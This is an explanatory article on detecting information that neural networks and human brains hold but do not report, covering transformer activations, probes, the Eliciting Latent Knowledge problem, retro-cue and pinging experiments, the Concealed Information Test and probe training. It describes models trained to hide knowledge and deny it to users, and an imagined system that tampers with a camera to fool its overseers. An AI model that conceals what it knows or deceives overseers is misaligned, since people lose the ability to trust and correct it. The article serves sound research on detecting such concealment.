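# Detecting information that a neural network holds but does not report

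## What it means for a network to hold something it does not report

A neural network is a computer program that does many simple calculations, whose results depend on a large set of numbers called weights. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights, example after example, until the program's outputs are close to the desired ones. Between input and output, the program computes many intermediate numbers, which can carry information that never appears in the output. This information is called latent content. The term also applies to people, whose brains may register something they do not report.

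Much of the research on latent content concerns language models, which are networks that continue a text one small piece at a time. Researchers look for this content in a few ways. They train small classifiers, called probes, to predict a property from the network's internal numbers. They use a second language model, called a verbalizer, to describe those numbers in words. Or they give the network a second cue, which is a later question that tests whether unreported content is still available. The second cue comes from experiments on people.

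### Inside a language model

The standard design for a language model is the transformer, which takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, fragments of words or special characters) and turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers. Gemma 3-4B, a small model from Google, uses 2,560 numbers per token (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*). Each vector then passes through a stack of layers, 34 in this model, and every layer reads the vector and adds something to it. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. Any number or vector that the network computes along the way is called an activation.

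A list of numbers can represent a concept by defining a direction in space. In a toy example from the blog Astral Codex Ten, texts about cats produce average activations of [0.8, 0, 0.35] in three neurons. Treated as coordinates, these numbers define a direction, perhaps the "cat" direction. A real model has thousands of coordinates, so one vector can point partly along many such directions at once.

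Each layer has two parts. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, processes the vector at each position separately. Attention moves information between positions, and it works like this. From the residual stream at every position the network computes three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying with fixed weights. It compares the current position's query with the keys of the earlier positions and its own, turns the resulting scores into shares that add up to one, and adds up the values in those shares. If h is the residual stream at one position, then, leaving out a rescaling step, a layer does this:

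h′ = h + (weighted sum of values from this and earlier positions)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Information travels only forwards through the text. A token can draw on what came before it, never on what comes after.

While a model generates text, the software stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a key-value cache, so the model doesn't have to recompute them at each step. In Gemma 3-4B, this cache takes 136 KB per token, compared with 5 KB for a single residual vector.

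After the final layer, the network multiplies the vector at the last position by one more set of weights, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. With three candidates scoring 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The program picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

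A language model outputs much less than it computes. In Gemma 3-4B, the residual stream takes on 34 × 2,560 = 87,040 values for each token, counting only its state after each layer. That makes 87 million values for a conversation of a thousand tokens, but the model outputs only one token at each step. Some of the information in those values probably never reaches the output. It is harder to say whether that information counts as content.

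### Stored in the weights, or computed for this text

A network can hold information in two senses. Training can store a fact in the weights, where it remains whatever text the network is processing. The network can also compute something about the text it is processing, and that information exists only in the activations for that text.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) examines facts stored in a model's weights. A model that can't correctly name the famous band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis) may lack the fact, or may have it and fail to recall it. The researchers tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model counts as encoding a fact if it usually gives the right answer on at least one of two prompts that reproduce the original passage up to the answer. It counts as knowing the fact only if it usually gives the right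 answer to all four plain questions about it, two of which run in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts, yet failed to recall 25–33% of them without intermediate reasoning. Some of that gap comes from the definitions, since encoding requires success on only one prompt and knowing requires success on all four questions. But when the models could reason before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts that they encoded and could not recall directly, which is hard to explain if the facts were missing.

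*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example of unreported content that a network computes on the spot. Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Austin". The word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found a group of activation patterns that represented Texas, suppressed them, and substituted the patterns for California from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model's answer changed to "Sacramento", which shows that the model had computed the unreported middle step and that its answer depended on it.

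Lindsey and colleagues found something similar in rhyming verse. The model had to follow a line that ended in "grab it". At the line break, before writing any of the next line, it already carried patterns for "rabbit" and "habit". Altering those patterns changed the probability of the next line's final word. The researchers offer their cases as existence proofs, and how common this is remains unclear. They found planned words in about half of the poems they examined, and their tracing method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

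The Texas case also shows how the two senses combine. The weights always store the link between Dallas and Texas, but the pattern for Texas arises only when processing a text requires it.

### Three reasons for silence

A model sometimes leaves information out of a reply because nobody asked for it. For example, a user might paste in a marzipan cake recipe and ask how long to bake it, and the model might reply, "Forty minutes." Its activations may well carry the fact that the cake contains almonds, which would matter to a guest with a nut allergy.

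In other cases the user does ask, but the answer the network holds does not reach its output. Suppose a user asks who built an obscure 1950s motorcycle. Activations in the middle layers favour the small workshop that built it, but the final scores favour a famous firm, and the reply names that firm.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of loss in three open models, using about 1,700 factual questions. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it had not come up. They then ranked the candidates by the model's own output probabilities and, separately, by a classifier they had trained on its activations. They measured knowledge as the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer ranked higher. The classifier beat every ranking based on output probabilities. The relative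 gap averaged 40% and ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 tries.

Calderon and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on *Inside-Out*, later suggested that a network may be able to report facts that seem inaccessible if it is given the right prompt.

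Finally, a network may withhold an answer because it was trained or instructed to. For example, a shop's chatbot might be given the date of the next sale and told not to mention it. When a customer asks whether a sale is coming, the chatbot replies that it has no information, but then recommends waiting a week before buying a coat. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained models to behave in roughly this way. One gives advice that fits a user of a particular gender but, when asked, says it cannot tell the user's gender. In this case the hidden information at least affects the model's behaviour, and the experimenters know what it is because they put it there.

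Missing content looks much the same in a transcript whatever the reason for it, but the reason matters when someone tries to elicit that content. One more question would probably bring out the almonds, whereas an answer that training suppresses may stay suppressed however often the user asks.

### The token sequence fixes the activations

With the weights fixed, the token sequence determines the activations, because every step from tokens to scores is arithmetic. Chance comes in only when the program picks the next token, which then becomes part of the text like any other. The activations at a given position depend only on the tokens up to that position, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) formally sets out. The same paper cites a proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that, under certain conditions, which the older model GPT-2 meets, two different texts never produce the same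 full set of final-layer activations, so those activations also determine the text.

Anyone who has the weights and the transcript can discard the key-value cache and rebuild it, because keys and values are only the residual stream multiplied by fixed weights, with an extra rotation for the keys that depends on position. Qasim and colleagues tested this on six models with between 135 million and 4 billion weights. Each model generated the same 30 tokens with the cache as without it.

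The one qualification is that rounding can make a run with the cache differ from a run without it. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so (a + b) + c can differ very slightly from a + (b + c), and the two runs add numbers in different orders. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, compared the two kinds of run on three open models solving school mathematics problems. In the usual 16-bit arithmetic, the two texts diverged at some point in every case, but in 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps more digits, no token changed.

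This probably doesn't contradict Qasim and colleagues, though it appears to. Their proof assumes that both runs perform the operations in the same order. They also compared 30 tokens, while Chodavarapu and Xu allowed up to 128, so small errors had more tokens over which to grow.

An experiment in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, illustrates the size of the effect. The company asked one model 1,000 times to write about the physicist Richard Feynman, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". With software that fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 texts were identical. Rounding can change which token is chosen when two score almost the same, and the rest of the text then follows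 from that different token. Apart from this, and unless someone alters the activations by hand, the weights and the tokens determine everything the network computes.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

The best-known statement of the problem of extracting latent content is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report that the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, published in December 2021, before most of these experiments. It opens with an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond. A predictor network takes in camera footage and a proposed series of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show afterwards. The system then carries out whichever series of actions is predicted to produce footage that looks good to people.

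Some actions would tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond on its pedestal after a thief has taken the real one. People who watch the footage would approve of these actions. The argument is that a predictor that correctly forecasts the false picture must have taken the tampering into account somewhere. Christiano and colleagues say that the predictor "knows" about the tampering, and they put the word in quotation marks.

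One proposal is to question the predictor through a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers in plain language. People could train the reporter on easy cases, where they are sure what happened, and hope that it also answers correctly in cases too complicated for them to follow.

Two different reporters would pass that training. The direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. If the predictor keeps a record of what lies at every point in space, the translator searches that record for the diamond and reports that it is in the robber's bag. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the footage and reports that. In the easy cases people believe the truth, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same training score. They give different answers in the case of the tampered camera.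 When asked whether the diamond is still there, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". If the people who supply the training answers ever make mistakes, training will favour the simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues' argument is a thought experiment. To make the case definite, they assume that the predictor reasons over an explicit network of linked variables, one of which might record whether the camera is working. The knowledge then has a specific location, and the only difficulty is translating it. A trained network may not be organized this way. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* that later experiments have made the gap between internal knowledge and output an empirical matter. They cite studies in which activations predicted whether a statement was true even when the model's text was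 misleading. But such a prediction is itself a reading of the activations, and people disagree about what a reading proves.

### What a successful reading might mean

In the marzipan cake example, one of the methods might return "contains nuts" when applied to the model. If that result is correct, and the method is also right about many other recipes, there are still three possible explanations.

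Perhaps the network held the content, meaning that it inferred that the cake contains nuts while processing the recipe, and its activations represented this before anyone looked for it.

Perhaps the activations carried little more than the word "marzipan", and the probe or verbalizer added the association with almonds, which it had learned in its own training.

Alternatively, the question may have produced the information. If someone asks the model whether the cake is safe for a guest with a nut allergy, the question adds new tokens and activations, and the network may first work out the answer in those activations.

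The motorcycle type of case is no easier to interpret. The classifier that Gekhman and colleagues trained reads the activations for a question together with a candidate answer, so the right answer was already in the input when the classifier ranked it first. Their result shows that the activations differ between right and wrong answers once the network has processed them, but it doesn't show whether anything in the network indicated the right answer beforehand. For all three methods, defenders and sceptics can agree that a reading was accurate and still disagree about whether the network held the content, the reader inferred it, or the question produced it.

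## How a second cue tests for hidden content in people

A person who glances at a crowded notice board can usually name only a few of the notices. The others may never have registered, or they may have faded before the person could mention them. Asking for a fuller description doesn't show which happened, because the person leaves out the same notices either way. Psychologists try to find out by giving a second cue, after the board is out of sight, that directs the person to one part of it. If people can describe whichever part is cued, more of the board must have registered than they could list.

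### The inference step by step

The reasoning has four steps, and each depends on an assumption.

1. A person fails to report part of some earlier material, or researchers fail to decode it, which means that they can't work out from brain recordings what it was. This assumes that the failure is real. A cautious person may keep quiet about something half seen, and recordings may miss a signal that is merely weak.
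2. A cue arrives that does not itself supply the missing content. This assumes that nobody could work the content out from the cue, even with the help of general knowledge and a few remembered fragments.
3. The content becomes available, in the person's report or in the recordings. This assumes that the improvement is more than lucky guessing, and that it came from the cue and not from the passing of time or the expectation of a test.
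4. Therefore the brain had stored the content in the meantime. This assumes that it stored the content itself, and not just raw material from which the person assembled the content once the cue arrived.

A cue can easily give away the information it is meant to test for. Suppose someone comes home from a party and can't describe the man who stood by the door. Asking "What was the man by the door wearing?" gives them only his location. If they are asked "Was he wearing a kilt?" and say yes, they may only be agreeing with the question. Asking "What was the Scottish man by the door wearing?" doesn't mention a kilt, but it makes a kilt a good guess.

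### Sperling's partial report

The psychologist George Sperling published the classic experiment in 1960. He flashed arrays of letters for a twentieth of a second. When he asked for the whole array, people reported four or five letters no matter how many he had shown, though they often insisted they had seen more. On other trials, a tone sounded just after the letters vanished. A high tone meant they should report the top row, a medium tone the middle row and a low tone the bottom row.

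People couldn't prepare for a particular row, because the tone was unpredictable and came after the letters had gone. Their score on the cued row therefore estimates how much they could have reported from any row, much as a student's marks on a few randomly chosen questions estimate how much of the course the student knows. With three rows of four letters, people reported about 76% of the cued row, or three letters out of four. The calculation is:

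letters available = share of the cued row reported × letters in the array = 0.76 × 12 ≈ 9.1

That is about twice what people could report when asked for everything. The advantage shrank when the tone came later, and it had almost disappeared after a delay of one second. The usual explanation is that a detailed visual trace, called iconic memory, outlasts the display by a fraction of a second. By the time a person has named four letters, the trace of the others has faded.

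The tone indicates which row to report but gives no information about its letters, so Sperling's result is very hard to explain unless information about some nine letters outlasted the display. That doesn't settle whether people saw all nine. The philosopher Ian Phillips argued in 2011 that the tone may help to determine what people perceive. Perception takes time, and the tone may sound before the brain has settled how the array looked. In that case people see the cued row clearly because of the tone, and they may never have seen the other rows in the same detail. Nine letters would then be "available" in the sense that people could have seen any one row clearly, even if they never saw all three clearly at once.

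Philosophers who think people see the whole array can point to what people say about it. Phillips's argument weakens the case that the tone reveals an earlier experience, but it leaves the case that the tone reveals stored information largely intact. The tone sounds the same whichever letters the row contains, so the letters' identities must come from something the brain kept. That may have been only a pattern of light and dark, which people turned into letters once they knew where to attend.

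### Cues that bring out a missed stimulus

Phillips's argument works only if a late cue can change perception itself. Sperling's arrays are a poor test of this because they hold more letters than a person can remember, so people may see more than they report. In *Retrospective Attention Gates Discrete Conscious Access to Past Sensory Stimuli*, Thibault, van den Berg and colleagues (2016) avoided this problem by showing a single item.

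Seventeen people looked at the centre of a screen with an empty ring on either side. A very faint patch of stripes appeared in one ring for 50 milliseconds. One of the rings dimmed briefly 100 or 400 milliseconds after the patch appeared, drawing attention to the patch's side or the opposite side. Psychologists call this a retro-cue because it directs attention to something that has already gone. At the end of each trial, a marker showed where the patch had been, and participants turned a second patch until its stripes matched the ones they remembered. The dimming did not indicate the angle of the stripes, yet people were more accurate when it occurred on the patch's side, even when it came 400 milliseconds after the patch appeared.

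There are two ways in which a retro-cue could produce this benefit. It could keep a patch that people had already seen from blurring in memory, or it could rescue a patch that they would otherwise have missed. The researchers distinguished them by treating the errors as a mixture:

p(x) = g × 1/(2π) + (1 − g) × V(x)

Here x is the error in the angle, expressed on a full circle, and g is the share of trials on which the person was guessing, so that every error was equally likely. V, a bell-shaped curve centred on zero, describes the errors on the remaining trials. Protecting a memory from blur would make V narrower, and rescuing a missed patch would lower g. Nearly all of the benefit came from a lower g. A "guess" in this model is an answer that carries no information about the angle, so the model doesn't measure awareness directly. But the same group had already found that such cues made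 people better at detecting a patch and made them rate it as more visible.

This result partly supports Phillips, since a cue that comes several hundred milliseconds after an event can apparently alter what a person sees. It also supports the second-cue inference, because the angle of the stripes must have survived in some form for the cue to recover it.

In *Consciously detecting and recognizing a past visual word*, Rimsky Robert, Lisi and colleagues (2026) asked whether a retro-cue still works after the visual trace has gone. They showed participants French words for between 12 and 48 milliseconds each, and masked each word with meaningless symbols immediately before and after it to keep people from seeing it. About 215 milliseconds after the word disappeared, participants heard another word that was either related or unrelated to it in meaning. After "hedgehog", for example, they might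 hear "porcupine" or "automaton".

In three experiments with a total of 51 participants, hearing a related word made people better at naming the hidden word, mainly when the hidden word had been on the screen for longer. It also made them better at telling trials with a hidden word from trials without one. It did not help them say whether the hidden word was in capitals or lowercase, or whether it had appeared above or below the centre of the screen. The researchers propose that the brain had processed the hidden word's meaning before the mask disrupted its visual details, and that the spoken word then reactivated this meaning, which reached awareness without the details.

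A related spoken word is a riskier cue than a tone or a dimming ring, because someone who hears "porcupine" could sensibly guess "hedgehog". To estimate how often people guessed, Rimsky Robert and colleagues counted how often people in the trials with unrelated words named something that went with the spoken word, such as "bee" after hearing "hive". They then used that rate to correct for guessing in both kinds of trial.

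Partial glimpses are harder to rule out. Someone who caught the letters "edg" and then heard "porcupine" could work out the word without recovering any hidden meaning. But someone who glimpsed letters would usually know whether they were capitals, so if glimpses explained the benefit of a related cue, people who named the word correctly should have known its case as often after a related cue as after an unrelated one. In the first experiment, they knew the case of 92.9% of the words they named correctly after an unrelated cue, but only 86.3% after a related one. In the second experiment, accuracy about position fell from 98.5% to 85.7%.

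These figures also show that people usually knew the visual details. If the related cue added some words whose case people could only guess, with a 50% chance of being right, those words would need to make up about 15% of the total to explain the drop from 92.9% to 86.3%. People had probably seen most of the words they named after a related cue anyway. People who name a word by a lucky guess also don't know its case, so this check depends on how well the researchers removed such guesses.

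Four further experiments, with 72 new participants, avoided the problem because nobody had to name the word. The spoken cue was the hidden word itself, and participants only reported the word's case and how visible it had been. The cue improved both detection and knowledge of case when it came before the masks and the word, but only detection when it came afterwards. Combining a glimpse with the cue should work in either order, so this difference is the best evidence that something other than glimpses was involved.

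The effects on detection were small, though, and in the second experiment the benefit for naming was not statistically significant at any single duration. Rimsky Robert and colleagues accept that people caught glimpses of letters in every condition. The experiments make it likely that a word's meaning can outlast its appearance, but they probably can't show how often this happens.

### Memories that disappear from brain recordings

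In the experiments described so far, content was missing from what people said. It can also be missing from recordings of their brain activity, even when they evidently remember it. This happens with working memory, which keeps information available for a few seconds after it has gone from view.

In 2012, Lewis-Peacock and colleagues used a double retro-cue task. People in a brain scanner memorised two items of different kinds, such as a word and a set of lines. A first cue showed which item the next test would be about. After that test, a second cue picked either the same item or the other one for a second test. People had to keep the uncued item in mind during the first test because they might still need it for the second.

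The researchers had trained a classifier to recognise which kind of item a person was holding in memory from patterns of activity in the scans. After the first cue, the evidence for the cued item stayed high, while the evidence for the uncued item fell to the level of a kind of item that had not appeared on that trial. When the second cue selected the previously uncued item, the evidence for it returned and people could answer questions about it. The second cue meant only "now the other one" and contained no information about what that item was, so the brain must have kept that information somewhere.

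One proposal, which neuroscientists call activity-silent memory, is that the brain stored the memory without any continuing activity. When neurons fire, they temporarily change the strength of the connections between them, and these changes can outlast the firing. New activity that passes through the changed connections should then have a pattern that depends on the memory.

In *Revealing hidden states in visual working memory using electroencephalography* (2015), Wolff, Ding and colleagues tested this with a method now called pinging, which they compared to sonar. Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. Twenty-four people memorised the angle of a striped disc and later judged whether a second disc was turned clockwise or anticlockwise from it. On half of the trials, a bright bull's-eye, which participants were told to ignore, appeared about 1.2 seconds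 into the delay between the discs. The bull's-eye was always the same, so any difference in the brain's response to it that depended on the remembered angle must have come from the memory.

To decode the angle, the researchers compared the pattern of voltages across 17 electrodes at the back of the head on each trial with the average patterns for similar angles and for perpendicular ones. If it was reliably closer to the average for similar angles, the signal carried information about the memory. Decoding was good while people looked at the disc, fell almost to chance during the delay, and rose again about 200 milliseconds after the bull's-eye.

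People might have revived the memory themselves when the bull's-eye appeared, because on the other half of the trials the test came at that moment. Wolff and colleagues therefore varied the time of the bull's-eye by 60 milliseconds. The recovery shifted by about the same amount, which is far too precise to come from people simply expecting a test.

The recovered pattern did not match the pattern from when people first saw the disc, so the ping did not simply replay the original activity. This mismatch is compatible with the sonar idea, since an echo depends on both the signal and the shape of whatever it meets.

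In 2017, Wolff's group used tasks in which people remembered two striped discs. When people would be tested on only one disc, a ping revealed that disc but not the other. When they would be tested on both, one sooner and one later, the ping also revealed the disc to be tested later, which the researchers had not been able to detect in the voltages just before the ping. A ping thus seemed to reveal any memory that a person still needed, whether or not the person was attending to it.

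Rose and colleagues had reported something similar in 2016, using magnetic pulses through the skull instead of a picture. In a double retro-cue task, a pulse briefly made the uncued item decodable again, but only while people might still need that item. The effect was stronger when the pulse reached a brain region that handled that kind of item.

### Silent or merely faint

All these results support the claim that the brain had stored the uncued item. The claim that it did so silently is much less certain, because it depends on a failure to detect activity.

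The 2015 data already gave some reason for doubt. When Wolff and colleagues analysed only the trials with a bull's-eye, decoding became patchy after about the first 600 milliseconds. With all the trials, and so twice the data, they could decode the angle until about the time the bull's-eye appeared, which suggests the signal was faint. They described their experiment as a proof of concept for the method, not as the definitive test of silent memory.

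*Restoration of fMRI Decodability Does Not Imply Latent Working Memory States* (Schneegans and Bays, 2017) makes the general argument with a model of a neural network in the brain, in which both items stay active throughout but attention amplifies the cued one. Suppose a classifier needs a signal of strength 3 to detect an item despite the noise in a scan. An uncued item with a strength of 2 looks absent, then seems to reappear when a cue raises its strength to 6. The model therefore explains every observation in the double retro-cue task without a silent store.

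Stokes, Muhle-Karbe and Myers (2020), in *Theoretical distinction between functional states in working memory*, object that two items held in the same kind of pattern, and differing only in strength, should interfere with each other. The weaker one should also lose detail, yet people can often return to an item they had set aside and recall it with little loss. A task by Muhle-Karbe, Myers and Stokes (2021), in *A Hierarchy of Functional States in Working Memory*, supports their objection. Participants kept two angles in mind for 16 consecutive trials, and a tone before each trial signalled which one to use. They could switch between the angles without becoming less precise. This makes a simple difference in strength look like an incomplete explanation, though it doesn't refute Schneegans and Bays, in whose model weak activity is enough to preserve a memory and attention mainly makes it easier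 to read out.

Stokes and colleagues also point out that people tend to confuse whether a memory affects current behaviour with whether neurons are firing to maintain it. A waiter serving one table has to remember the next table's order without letting it affect what he puts down. That order is latent in the sense that it doesn't influence what he is doing, but his neurons may or may not be firing to maintain it. If they are, the activity could be in a different brain region, or in a different pattern within the same region. They mention a scanning study in which researchers could decode uncued items only from areas towards the top and front of the brain, so a search confined to visual areas would have missed them.

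The most direct challenge to the pinging results came from a reanalysis of the same recordings. In *Pinging the brain with visual impulses reveals electrically active*, Barbosa, Lozano-Soldevilla and Compte (2021) examined both raw voltage and alpha power, which is the strength of the brain's rhythm at roughly ten cycles per second. In the 2017 data, alpha power carried the angle of the unattended disc throughout the delay before the ping. The evidence from raw voltage was weaker, with all the trials pooled giving a result just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). When they selected the recording sessions with the clearest signals early in the delay, they could decode the unattended disc from voltage before the ping too. The ping revived memories only in those sessions. None of the analyses detected discs that people no longer needed.

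If the memory was active all along, the ping must do something other than reactivate it. Barbosa and colleagues suggest that the ping may reduce random variation between trials, which would make the same signal easier to detect. For example, a signal of strength 2 is easier to find in noise of strength 2 than in noise of strength 4. Alternatively, the ping may briefly strengthen activity that is already there. The researchers found that variation between trials fell after a ping, whereas in their simulation of a silent memory it rose because the input reactivated the memory on only some trials.

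Variation also rose after the magnetic pulses in Rose and colleagues' data. Unlike visual pings, magnetic pulses affect how well people remember, so Barbosa and colleagues accept that the pulses may have revived a silent memory. But they warn that small shifts in the coil's position could also have increased the variation.

A later experiment partly answers them. In *Maintenance of color memoranda in activity-quiescent working memory states*, by Kandemir, Wilhelm and colleagues (2024), 30 people memorised two colours, and a cue then showed which one would be tested. Alpha power revealed both colours briefly after the cue, then only the cued one until the ping. After the ping, the voltages revealed both colours. People's answers were also shifted slightly away from the uncued colour, so it was still in memory. A silent memory should produce this pattern, and the researchers had checked the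 measure that Barbosa and colleagues recommend. But the evidence for silence is again a failure to detect something. Before the ping, the voltages did not reveal even the cued colour, although alpha power showed that it was active, so these recordings can miss an active memory.

Karabay, Wolff and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviorally Irrelevant Feature Matching Increases Neural and Behavioral Working Memory Readout*, tested what a ping does. Thirty people remembered the angle of a disc with widely or narrowly spaced stripes, though the spacing didn't matter for the task. The ping was a bull's-eye with widely or narrowly spaced rings. Cells in the visual system respond to particular spacings, so a bull's-eye with the same spacing as the disc should work better if the ping acts on the neurons that hold the memory. Spacing should make no difference if the ping only quietens the brain in general.

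Matching pings revealed the angle better than non-matching ones, although the difference over the main time window was modest (p = 0.04). Both kinds of ping reduced the variation between trials, and the researchers found no difference in how much. A general reduction in noise therefore can't fully explain the advantage, and the ping seems to interact with the memory itself. But as Karabay and colleagues say, the same thing would happen if the ping boosted neurons that were already firing, so the result doesn't show whether the memory was silent.

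### The Concealed Information Test

Researchers deliberately leave the content out of the cues in these experiments. That doesn't work with a person who is hiding what they know, because they can refuse to report a memory even when a question directs them to it. The Concealed Information Test instead presents the content itself, mixed with decoys, and measures responses that are hard to control.

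Suppose a burglar took a teapot and the police have kept this secret. An examiner asks a suspect whether the stolen object was a clock, a camera, a teapot, a violin or a fur coat, and records how much the suspect's fingers sweat after each one. The five objects are equally plausible to someone who knows nothing about the burglary, but the burglar recognises the teapot and tends to sweat more after hearing it named, even while denying everything.

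An innocent person still has a one in five chance of responding most strongly to the teapot, so examiners ask about several details. With six questions, the chance that an innocent person responds most strongly to the true detail every time is (1/5)⁶, or 1 in 15,625. Guilty people don't always respond most strongly to the true detail, so in practice the scoring is more lenient. The psychologist David Lykken, who introduced the method in 1959, gave two points when the true detail produced the largest response and one point when it produced the second largest. An innocent person would score 3.6 out of 12 on average. Lykken had 49 students act out a theft, a murder, both or neither, and tested each of them on both crimes. The test identified 44 of the 50 cases of guilt and cleared all 48 cases of innocence.

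In 1991, Farwell and Donchin measured a brain response instead of sweating. The response, called the P300, is a rise in voltage that EEG detects about 300 milliseconds or more after a person notices something rare and meaningful. Twenty people each acted out one of two spy scenarios and later watched phrases on a screen, a few of which came from a scenario. Each person took the test once on their own scenario and once on the other, which they knew nothing about. Of the 40 tests, 35 gave the correct answer, 5 were inconclusive and none was wrong.

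The decoys serve the same purpose as leaving out the content in the other experiments. The examiner supplies both "teapot" and "violin" in the same way, so a consistent difference in the person's responses to them has to come from something the person already knows. That difference shows only that the person recognises the detail, which is easier than recalling it. A burglar who responds to the word "teapot" may not have been able to name the object without help.

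The test also doesn't show how the person learned the detail. A witness or someone who had read about the teapot in a newspaper would respond to it, but a burglar who grabbed a bag without looking inside would not. The high accuracy was measured in small groups of volunteers who had learned the details recently, had little to lose, and mostly weren't trying to beat the test. In 2004, Rosenfeld and colleagues taught people to secretly do something, such as wiggle a toe, whenever certain decoys appeared, which made those decoys meaningful too. In one of their experiments, the P300 test caught 82% of guilty participants who used no tricks and 18% of those who did.

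## The case for trained probes

The studies that looked for set-aside memories in the brain used classifiers trained to recognise content from recordings. A probe does the same for a neural network, with much better data. Scalp electrodes pick up a blurred mixture of signals from a great many neurons, whereas a researcher with a network's weights can copy any activation exactly.

Defenders of probes argue that a network holds a fact it fails to report if a simple classifier, trained on some examples to recover the fact from the network's activations, also recovers it on new examples where the network's output gets it wrong. They reason that the classifier is too simple to have worked out the answer by itself, so the answer must have been in the activations. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) describes models whose internal encoding "may identify the correct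 answer" while their output is repeatedly wrong. By 2026 the idea was common enough that *Split Personality Training* (2026) listed it as established by earlier work.

### How to build a probe

Suppose researchers want a probe that separates true statements from false ones. They collect many short statements of both kinds, such as "The Danube flows through Vienna" and "The Danube flows through Madrid", and run each one through the network. They copy the residual stream at one layer and one position, often the last token, because by then the network has processed the whole statement. This gives one vector h per statement, which they label y = 1 if the statement is true and y = 0 if it is false.

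The simplest way to get a probe from this collection is the difference of means. If μ₁ is the average vector for the true statements and μ₀ the average for the false ones, then:

w = μ₁ − μ₀

s = w · h + b

Here w · h is the sum of each activation multiplied by the matching number in w. The constant b equals −w · (μ₁ + μ₀)/2, which puts the boundary halfway between the two averages. A positive score s counts as "true" and a negative one as "false".

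Imagine a network with only two activations per token:

| Statement | Activations | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Danube flows through Vienna | (2, 0) | true | 1.5 |
| The Nile flows through Cairo | (4, 2) | true | 3.5 |
| The Danube flows through Madrid | (0, 1) | false | −3.5 |
| The Nile flows through Oslo | (2, 3) | false | −1.5 |

The averages are (3, 1) for the true statements and (1, 2) for the false ones, so w is (2, −1), b is −2.5, and the score is 2h₁ − h₂ − 2.5. The score separates the true statements from the false ones, which neither activation does on its own. The first activation, for instance, is 2 for both Vienna and Oslo.

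The more important test uses a topic that the researchers left out of training. Suppose "Verdi composed *Aida*" produces the activations (3, 2) and "Verdi composed *Carmen*" produces (1, 1). The scores are 1.5 and −1.5, so the probe is right about both. If the true statements about rivers had happened to name bigger cities, the probe might have learned only to detect big cities, and testing it on statements about composers would probably have exposed this.

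Logistic regression, the other common method, turns the score into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A score of 1.5 gives 82%. The method then adjusts w and b to make the average of the following loss as small as possible, usually with a small extra penalty for large weights:

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

A true statement with p = 0.82 adds a loss of 0.20, and one with p = 0.10 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes add the most loss. Logistic regression uses any difference that helps separate the training examples, while the difference of means uses only the class averages. Logistic regression therefore tends to be more accurate on similar examples, but some of the differences it uses may be quirks of the training set.

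Researchers usually score a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true example scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Looking for truth without labels

Researchers can only label questions that somebody can answer. In the diamond thought experiment, nobody can label the cases that matter most. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a way to train a probe without labels. CCS is now mainly of historical interest, but the dispute about it still shapes how researchers judge probes.

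CCS starts from contrast pairs. Each pair is a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", written once with the answer "Yes" and once with the answer "No". Exactly one of the two answers must be true, even if nobody knows which.

The activations for the two texts also differ simply because the texts end in different words. CCS removes this difference by subtracting the average "Yes" vector from each "Yes" vector, and doing the same for "No". Suppose that ending in "Yes" adds 10 to some activation and being true adds 1. True "Yes" texts then have the value 11 and false ones 10, while true "No" texts have the value 1 and false ones 0. If half of each group is true, the averages are 10.5 and 0.5, so after the subtraction every true text has the value 0.5 and every false one −0.5.

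The probe then assigns each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version, and training adjusts it to reduce the sum of two terms:

consistency = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence = [the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻]²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve this by always answering 0.5, which is useless, so the confidence term penalizes that answer. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, it is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. To answer the question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which for 0.9 and 0.2 gives an 85% probability of "Yes". The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale stands for "true", since swapping the ends changes nothing. In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment was more accurate.

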